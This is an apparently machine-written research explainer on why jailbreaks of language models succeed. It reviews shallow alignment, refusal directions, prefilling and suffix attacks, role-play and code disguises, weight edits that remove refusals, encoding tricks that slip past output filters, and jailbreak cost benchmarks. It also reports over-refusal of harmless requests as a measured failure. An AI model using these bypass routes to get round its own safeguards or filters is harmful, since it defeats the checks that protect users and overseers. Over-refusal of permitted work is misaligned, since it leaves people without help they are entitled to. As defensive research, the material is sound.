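A developer might train a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel, using thousands of English conversations that teach it to back out at any point in a response. A reader then asks in Welsh and gets every ending. The success rate in Welsh is 100%, even though the training covered English responses through to the last token.

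How far a high rate should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would be if the training were not shallow. Bayes' rule gives the update:

$$\frac{P(\text{shallow} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{not shallow} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{shallow})}{P(\text{not shallow})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{shallow})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not shallow})}$$

Someone who gives shallow training a 50% chance, and thinks a high success rate is 95% likely if training is shallow and 80% likely otherwise, should move only to 54% after seeing one. A result with likelihoods of 90% and 30% would move the same person to 75%. A high rate is therefore weak evidence about the cause, and the useful experiments are those where the rival explanations predict different results.

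### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed the two oldest alternatives to the shallow-training explanation of jailbreaks. One is that following instructions can conflict with being safe. The other is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pre-training does.

If competing objectives are the cause, an attack should work better the more strongly it calls for helpfulness, and teaching a model to recover late in a response should help only if it also shifts the balance between helpfulness and safety. In practice, this explanation is hard to tell apart from shallow training, because both predict that attacks demanding an agreeable opening will work. Wei and colleagues classify these attacks as exploiting competing objectives, while Qi and colleagues attribute their success to shallowness.

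Later research has looked for the conflict inside the network. *SpecCloak* (2026) reports that Deng and colleagues identified attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that promote continuing the text and others that promote safety, and found that the two groups compete. This is more direct evidence of a conflict than a success rate. But the shallow account also depends on a pull towards continuing the text to explain why a model keeps going after a compliant opening, so the finding is consistent with both accounts.

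Mismatched generalisation makes a clearer prediction. A model should comply from the outset with harmful requests in forms that its safety training never covered, and training it to recover from harmful openings in its answers to familiar forms of request shouldn't help much. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that combining attack techniques raised the success rate on one of OpenAI's open-weight models from one of seven categories of harm (14.3%) to five (71.4%), which is a very small sample. The paper gives no separate results for two of the three techniques, so it isn't clear that the model could resist each of them alone.

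The same paper argues that reinforcement learning only changes how likely a model is to do things it can already do, which would leave harmful abilities in place. The paper bases this argument on studies of reasoning and extends it to safety by analogy.

### Surface cues in reasoning models

A model can also learn to refuse for the wrong reasons. In *DeShortcut-Align*, researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group argue that reasoning models learn to rely on two surface cues, the chat template (the fixed markers that wrap each message in a conversation) and sensitive vocabulary such as "exploit". Both cues accompany harmful requests in the training data and are easier to learn than how to judge what the user intends.

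The researchers followed one model through reinforcement learning. During the first 40 steps, its reward and the safety gap between requests with and without the template both grew quickly. From step 40 to step 100 the gap narrowed, but the model refused more and more harmless requests, which suggests that it had switched to judging requests by keywords. After that, the reward was close to its maximum, so there was almost nothing left for training to correct, even though the model still judged intent poorly.

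Researchers tested the dependence on format by removing the templates from several safety-trained models and leaving the users' instructions unchanged. Safety fell across the benchmarks. Shallow training doesn't obviously predict this, because nobody had supplied a harmful opening. Shallow training also doesn't predict over-refusal, but reliance on cues does. For example, a model that reacts to the word "exploit" will refuse a security engineer who uses it, and it may also answer a criminal who words the request differently.

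The proposed remedy works on the input. The researchers masked the words of each harmful request one at a time to find which most influenced the refusal, then had another model write harmless requests containing those words. They also trained the model to reach the same decision when it couldn't attend to the template. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the loss of safety without templates shrank by up to 72%, and over-refusal fell by more than 58%.

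However, removing the template also removes the usual sign that the model is in a conversation, so the model may continue the text as a base model would. Some of the drop in safety could therefore be a general loss of assistant behaviour, and testing the model on ordinary instructions without the template would show how much. Reliance on cues and shallowness can also occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

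### Fragility without safety training

Neural networks fail on adversarial inputs even in tasks without safety training. In 2013, researchers showed that altering an image too slightly for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Image classifiers don't refuse requests or generate opening tokens, so shallow alignment can't be the reason. A common explanation is that training controls a network's behaviour only near its training inputs, and an attacker can search for failures everywhere else.

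A language model's performance can vary widely even when no one is attacking it. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews work by Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the formatting of prompts in ordinary tasks and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by as much as 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4. The survey treats these results as a reason to test whether safety scores are equally sensitive to format, and does not claim that they are.

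If general fragility explains jailbreaks, training a model to withstand arbitrary disturbances should make it safer, even if nobody teaches it to recover from a harmful start. Some evidence supports this. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against small changes to token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, the resulting robustness carried over to suffix attacks and to PAIR. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of general fragility, because this training could also change how the model behaves later in its responses.

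General fragility is most plausible as an explanation for adversarial suffixes, which a program finds by search and which often look like gibberish. Qi and colleagues' recovery training only halved the success of suffix attacks on their main prompt set, so these attacks may have a second cause. General fragility explains less about persuasion or fictional scenarios, where the attacker writes ordinary prose and a person can see why the model might comply.

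### Autoregressive consistency

None of these rival explanations rules out shallow training, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it. Bach and colleagues attribute it to weak gradients at later positions, while Young attributes it to the point after which the harm can no longer change. Lyu, Jia and colleagues, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, base a third explanation on the tendency of language models to continue a response the way they began it.

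They call this tendency autoregressive consistency and define it for a base model and a set of texts. The model has the property if, for every text and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that at all later positions $t$

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{\le t}$ is the response so far and $y_{t+1}$ is the token that comes next in the text. In other words, from some point on the base model is almost certain how the text continues. Any finite text satisfies the definition if $t_c$ falls at its end, so the property matters only when $t_c$ comes early.

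Safety training data pairs each harmful request with a refusal or a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues assume that a base model, given the first few words of either one, can finish it on its own.

A model learns little from a token it already expects. In supervised training, the signal that pushes up the model's raw score $z$ for the correct token is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

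where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, the signal is 0.98. If it gives a later word 99%, the signal is 0.01.

The theorem extends this to whole training runs. Lyu and colleagues first show that at positions after $t_c$, the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the raw scores. One training step therefore hardly changes the probabilities at those positions, so the model remains nearly certain there and the same argument applies to the next step, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. For any fixed number of steps, a small enough learning rate keeps these later probabilities within a chosen distance of the base model's. The proof covers supervised training and direct preference optimisation,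 which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

The theorem requires a learning rate that halves when the number of training steps doubles, so it applies only when training moves the parameters a limited distance in total. It explains why safety training would affect the opening of a response first, but it doesn't prove that the effect must stay there if a developer keeps training.

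Lyu and colleagues also measured the probabilities, using 256 harmful instructions and the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many words would do equally well, and say the result supports a "soft" version of the assumption.

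The gap between 0.5 and near-certainty is a problem for the theorem, because the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.14 when $\epsilon = 0.01$ but 1, which is no reduction, when $\epsilon = 0.5$. The supervised signal for a later token with a probability of 0.5 is also still 0.5. If five opening tokens each have a probability of 0.1 and forty later ones each have a probability of 0.5, the signals total 4.5 for the opening and 20 for the rest. These totals are only a rough guide, since the signals can pull the parameters in different directions, but they don't suggest that training ignores everything after the opening.

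A weaker argument may still hold. Much of the remaining uncertainty could be about wording, such as whether a refusal already under way uses "request" or "question". The model would then keep learning from later tokens without learning anything more about when to refuse. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on the same safety data in different ways, with the same amount of ordinary instruction data mixed in. Prefilling attacks with 25 harmful tokens succeeded 75.3% of the time after training on plain refusals, and 3.8% of the time after training on refusals that follow a harmful start. With 100 tokens, the success rates were 84.3% and 20.9%. Both models had extra safety training, a control that the experiment by Qi and colleagues lacked, but only the one trained to recover from a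 harmful start became much more resistant. Rival explanations don't readily account for this difference, though it was measured on the attack most similar to the training.

Lyu and colleagues, however, argue that depth is only part of the explanation, because a model can also turn to a harmful answer late in a response that began as a refusal. They propose training a model to return to safe behaviour from any point in a response, especially those where it is most likely to continue harmfully. Against Llama-2 trained this way, suffix attacks succeeded on 2.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, compared with 34.5% for the original model, and PAIR succeeded on 1.0% instead of 7.5%. Neither comparison includes the control group with plain refusals. On this view, the underlying fault is the tendency to continue whatever has started, and the concentration of safety training in the first few tokens is one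 of its effects.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can investigate whether a jailbroken model fails to detect the harm or detects it and complies anyway. They examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and especially directions, which are patterns in those numbers that researchers can strengthen or erase.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one such pattern in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A small permanent edit to the weights also removed most refusals, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

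The edit didn't remove everything that could make a model refuse. The edited Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% without a system message, but only 22.6% with one containing Meta's standard safety instructions. Llama may have been following those instructions as it would follow any others, or it may have had another mechanism for refusing.

Later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, as described in *Minionese* (2026), found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, rather than a single one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones, and several pairs were close to 0. Yet steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also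 more harmless ones. The paper concludes that refusals share a common core, and that each category has additional features that affect the style of the refusal. One direction can therefore be enough to switch refusal on or off, even though other features are also involved.

None of this establishes whether the direction represents the harmfulness of a request or merely the decision to refuse it. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled those for accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. The activations seemed to reflect harmfulness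 at the first position and the coming decision about whether to refuse at the second.

This similarity could have other explanations, so they added a causal test. They asked the model whether each of a set of harmless instructions could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. When they steered the model along the harmfulness direction, its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they steered it along the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No", even though the same steering makes a model refuse ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the refusal direction does not represent the model's judgement about harm.

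Zhao and colleagues then found that refusal signals were weak overall in jailbreaks, while the harm signal stayed strong for some attacks. They built a detector from the harm signal alone. On requests that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

Different attacks seem to interfere at different points. In *HARC* (2026), researchers measured both signals while models read three kinds of jailbreak:

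- A role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact.
- PAIR's revised prompts raised the refusal signal but pushed the harm signal to the harmless side.
- An attack that disguises the request as a programming task suppressed both, so that the prompt looked almost harmless.

Three successful jailbreaks can therefore have three different immediate causes. The disguised request fits mismatched generalisation, because the model apparently doesn't recognise the harm in that form. The role-play prompt looks more like a conflict of objectives, and *SpecCloak* describes further work in which role-play weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing. PAIR is harder to interpret because its revisions can change what the user is asking for, so a weaker harm signal may be partly correct.

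As the models wrote their answers, both signals returned strongly for role-play and PAIR and moderately for the disguised requests, but too late to change the response. This fits the shallow account well, since the relevant information is present but no longer affects what the model writes. It also matches Zhang and colleagues' finding that repeating the marker that opens the assistant's turn could restore refusals in the middle of a harmful response.

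Zhang and colleagues also compared activations for harmful and harmless conversations as the response progressed. The two sets overlapped directly after the prompt. Further into the response, they became easier to separate at a reinserted marker but harder to separate at the last ordinary token. The classifier that used the marker activations still detected almost every harmful response after 2,500 harmful tokens. It also worked on DeepSeek models, although repeating the marker was less effective at making those models refuse. Some models' activations evidently contain information about harm that does not lead to a refusal, even when the marker is reinserted.

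Prefilling gives the starkest contrast between refusal rates and internal harm signals. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), prefilling the opening of a small Qwen model's reply cut its refusal rate from 100% to 3%. A classifier of internal harm signals still scored the requests that the model answered under attack at 0.975 on average, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests without an attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. Prefilling leaves the request unchanged, which makes the high score under attack less surprising.

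The classifier in that study flagged 97% of harmful requests phrased like those in AdvBench, but only 49% of unsafe requests phrased differently. Training it on a wider mixture made it more sensitive but raised its false alarm rate on harmless requests from 12% to 64%. Some of what researchers call a harm signal may therefore reflect familiar phrasing, and other classifiers could have the same weakness.

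A more basic limit of such evidence is that a classifier can find information in the activations that the model never uses. And recognising harm in a response that already contains 2,500 harmful tokens mostly requires reading comprehension. Erasing or adding a direction is a better test because it shows whether that direction influences the output, but it doesn't show where the information came from. Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-trained models, so they leave open the possibility that the models learned to recognise harm in pre-training and that safety training only connected this ability to refusal.

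### Few tokens, few components, easily undone

If a model recognises harm and still complies, whether its safety training is shallow depends on what "shallow" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

| Meaning of "shallow" | How researchers test it | Example of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training affects only a few tokens | Compare the model with its base model at each position, or see whether it recovers from a harmful start | Prefilled openings make many chat models comply |
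| Refusal depends on a few internal components | Erase or add a pattern in the activations | One direction controls refusal in 13 open models |
| Safety training is easily undone | Edit the weights slightly or train the model a little further | Six updates on harmful examples make Llama-2 comply |

A model can be shallow in one of these ways and not in another. The recovery-trained Llama of Qi and colleagues stayed safe much further into a response, but its safety was still fairly easy to undo, since it answered most harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples. How far safety extends into a response also depends on the training method. *SAVeR$^2$* reports a sustained effect in a reasoning model that its researchers trained for this purpose.

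*ShallowDefend* shows that concentrating safety in a short span isn't necessarily a weakness. Training Llama-3.1-8B to commit to a decision before each reply raised its average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% on five tests of attacks spread over several messages. Removing the decision line from training reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried. The training also increased over-refusal, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the result doesn't show how well the decision would withstand an attacker who targets it.

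Relying on few components and being easy to remove are more closely related, because an attacker with access to the weights can disable a behaviour that depends on one direction by removing that direction. But the two properties don't always occur together, since fine-tuning can also undo a widely distributed behaviour if enough harmful examples push all of its parts the same way. Someone who can only send messages cannot edit the weights, so a model that is shallow in this sense may still resist ordinary jailbreaks.

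For a model that recognises harm but complies, the answer therefore depends on whether we mean its outputs or its information about harm. Qi and colleagues look at outputs, and in their sense safety training is shallow if the refusal disappears once the response has begun badly. The model's information about harm is not shallow in that sense, because researchers can still detect it thousands of tokens later. Zhao and colleagues report that it also survived malicious fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful instructions. The weak part seems to be the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

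Developers can train that connection. The HARC method fine-tunes a model so that its harm and refusal directions are connected, both while it reads the prompt and while it writes the response. According to the abstract of *HARC*, this improved safety without sacrificing general capabilities. The models must already have had some usable representation of harm for the fine-tuning to connect it to refusal.

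*EvalSafetyGap* cautions against inferring from a removable refusal direction that all of a model's safety is a filter on top of an unchanged base model. Studies that locate refusal in particular directions or layers support only the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular in the models tested. A model can also behave safely without refusing, for example by explaining the general principles and leaving out the dangerous details. An experiment that switches refusals on and off does not show where in the network that restraint comes from.

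## What stricter tests of deployed systems find

Most of the experiments on causes used open models, many of them small, so their results don't settle whether commercial systems give dangerous help under attack. Several organisations have tested this directly, using requests that almost everyone would consider harmful and recording the money, time or number of attempts each jailbreak took.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

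In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks models by what it costs to break them. Timm and colleagues attacked four companies' flagship models through the companies' own interfaces, so an attack had to get past any filters as well as the model's training.

The researchers used 360 requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The others ask for technical details that have little or no legitimate use, and two outside specialists rated each of these. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and industrial knowledge overlap. But every model refused almost all of those requests when the researchers sent them ten times without a jailbreak, so few of them can be questions that a model would answer without one.

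The researchers scored the responses with their strict three-part judge, so vague answers failed, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work. An attack counts as universal only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

The researchers built 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques. They made 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500. Each attack had to work on half of a sample of eight requests per area, then on half of another 24, before the researchers ran it on all 72. None of the attacks adapted to the model's replies.

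| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. Experience mostly helped the expert exploit the same weak points as the random attacks, but more often. The success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the five areas and the two weaker models.

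### How the dollar figures work

The average cost is simply the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a thrifty attacker would spend to find a single one:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{queries per attack} \times \text{attacks tried}$$

Suppose a query costs 10 cents and one attack in 50 is universal. Testing 50 attacks on 103 requests each, the number the researchers consider enough to confirm that an attack is reliable, would cost $515. If the attacker first tries each attack on eight requests and only five attacks pass, the total falls below $100. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

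By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for either model in biology. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok in the cyber area, probably because it uses the simple average. The technical results also contradict the statement's claim that the $58 attack works in every area tested, because $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one area, and none was universal in biology.

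The $14,000 figure for Claude and GPT is an estimated minimum, not a measured price. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks is probably below 0.3%, and the researchers convert that limit into a minimum cost. Their detailed estimates give the same minimum of $14,200 wherever they found no working attack, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of a particular model.

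The judge's errors may also partly explain the biology results, since it missed a third of the real jailbreaks in that area. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, so the miss rate can't be that high for every attack. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence than a count of zero in cyber, where the judge missed far fewer jailbreaks.

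Missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the clean results for Claude and GPT in the other areas. When humans checked the judge, they found no successful jailbreaks in the responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The ranking of the four models also stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of the cost formula.

The prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They also don't cover attacks that work on fewer than three-quarters of requests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) appeared in June, a few weeks before FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model. Both reports can be true, since a jailbreak that works on some requests need not be universal, and FAR.AI left out attacks that learn from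 a model's replies.

FAR.AI has had dealings with two of the companies it ranks. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5, and that both OpenAI and Google made fixes in response to its findings. One of the two companies ranked near the top of the leaderboard and the other near the bottom.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how much expert time a jailbreak takes. Its red-teamers work with leading AI companies and try to extract answers that violate the companies' policies. They look for a single attack that works across many malicious requests and produces answers roughly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This standard is stricter than FAR.AI's, which doesn't consider accuracy. But AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to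 prevent misuse, and its chapter on safeguards doesn't specify a judge, so outsiders have to take the scoring largely on trust.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get one leading model to help with biological misuse, by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, so a success rate alone would not have shown the 40-fold difference in time.

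That number comes from one search per model, and the length of a search depends partly on luck. If an expert were equally likely to succeed in every minute, search times for two equally strong models would still differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap because the expert needed a new attack, but the true factor could easily be 10 or 100. AISI also chose this pair to illustrate progress in one of the best-defended areas. It found much less progress for some other systems, for requests outside biology and for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

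AISI warns that a model's compliance in the timed comparison doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The comparison also timed experts, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack.

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. In a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

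AISI's experts broke every system they tested, while FAR.AI's attacks failed against two of its four. The tests covered different models, and a skilled person with hours to spare can find attacks that aren't on a fixed list of 1,500. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that Claude and GPT resist low-effort, widely available attacks, but weak evidence that they would resist AISI's experts.

### Newer models and looser tests

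All four models on the July leaderboard are now several months old. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has results for some of their successors. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons, based on private test items and attacks of one or several messages.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
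| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but if attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance of success per attempt would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries. Gray Swan's rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's zeros, because an attack that works on only a few requests raises the former but isn't universal, so it wouldn't count in FAR.AI's results.

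Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models whose names it conceals. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of those messages broke a model. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke a model, so the average doesn't show how widely participants differed in skill or persistence. Gray Swan is a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, but it publishes low rates as well as high ones.

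A small government test came closer to measuring whether chatbots give real assistance. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first but then helped the testers, and the office judged the information viable for planning attacks. Four tests in two scenarios show that such failures happen, but are too few to show how often.

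Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models and found a much wider spread. In its *Proprietary Problems*, attacks of several messages succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that hate speech, profanity and specialised advice dominated the failures on single messages. Such requests are less clearly dangerous than requests about nerve agents, so Cisco's highest rates are weaker evidence of dangerous help than FAR.AI's.

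In Cisco's most useful comparison, multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on than with it off. A customer who doesn't know about the setting could get a very different level of protection from the one measured in a published test.

### Scoring refusals and helpfulness together

None of these break rates counts refusals of harmless questions against a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does count them in the Safety Index it introduced on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive cyber operations, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and manipulation,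 where the right response is more often a matter of judgement.

The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Suppose the score is a weighted average with weights of 70% and 30%. A model that refuses everything would score $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0 = 70$. A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 95% of the harmless ones would score $0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 95 = 91.5$.

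Models that behave differently can still get the same score. With the same weights, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones gets 84.5, and so does a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. The second model fails to refuse harmful requests four times as often, so anyone worried about misuse needs to see the two rates separately.

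The index uses a strict definition of harmful requests but a looser definition of failure. It measures whether a model refuses, so it may score a useless answer to a harmful request the same as dangerous instructions. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped draw up the accompanying list of risks.

### Who stopped the request

The most useful part of the Safety Index for studying safety training may be its distinction between refusals by the model and refusals by the API, the interface through which a provider offers the model. A model refuses by writing a reply that declines to help, whereas an API refusal comes from a separate filter that blocks the exchange, perhaps before the model has processed the request. Both keep a harmful answer from the user, but only the model's own refusal is direct evidence of what it learned in training.

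Let $a$ be the share of requests on which the model itself would give a harmful answer under attack, and let $m$ be the share of those that get past the filters. The success rate for the whole system is then

$$\text{ASR} = a \times m$$

Suppose two developers want their models never to name the murderer in a detective novel. Under attack, the first model names the murderer 90% of the time, but a filter catches all but 2% of those replies. The second model has no filter and names the murderer 1.8% of the time. Both systems have an ASR of 1.8%, although the first model's training has almost completely failed. An attacker who gets past the first system's filter, for instance by having the model write in a code the filter can't read, will learn the murderer's name 90% of the time.

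A low rate for a deployed system is therefore compatible with shallow training, deep training or anything in between. A high rate is more informative because $m$ can't exceed 1, so $a$ must be at least as large as the measured ASR, apart from errors by the judge. When an attack on Grok or Gemini succeeded on 75% of the requests in an area, the model itself must have complied at least that often. The results for Claude and GPT give no such minimum, so their training could be much better than Grok's and Gemini's or not much better.

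Some evidence suggests that filters provide much of the protection in deployed systems. AISI says that safeguards in biology improved after developers added extra layers, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations, though it also credits newer safety training methods. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic's filters also stop most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried.

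Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks the expert found fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas. A new filter for biological requests would produce this pattern, since some filters cover only one kind of misuse. Extra training on biology alone would also produce it, and the leaderboard data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

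Counting API refusals separately helps, but it doesn't fully show what the model would have done on its own. Suppose that, of 100 harmful requests, a filter blocks 55 before they reach the model, and the model refuses 40 of the remaining 45. The model might have refused all of the blocked requests or none, so its own refusal rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. Finding out requires sending the same requests to the same model with the filter switched off, which usually takes the provider's cooperation.

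Anyone can run that test on open-weight models. Artificial Analysis runs these models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same, but tests closed models through their makers' interfaces. This is a sensible way to compare the risks that attackers pose but a poor way to compare safety training, because the closed models may have filters and the open ones don't.

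Without filters, $m$ is 1 and the success rate measures the model's own behaviour. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they controlled the start of its answer. No filter affected these results, and the contrast is what one would expect from Qi and colleagues' token-level account. The higher rate applies to attackers who can write part of the model's answer, which a provider can prevent on a hosted service.

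A model that is easy to break may still help a criminal less than a better-defended one would. The American and British AI institutes evaluated an earlier model in the same family, Kimi K3, and NIST reports that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its developer can release a better-protected successor, but can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded.
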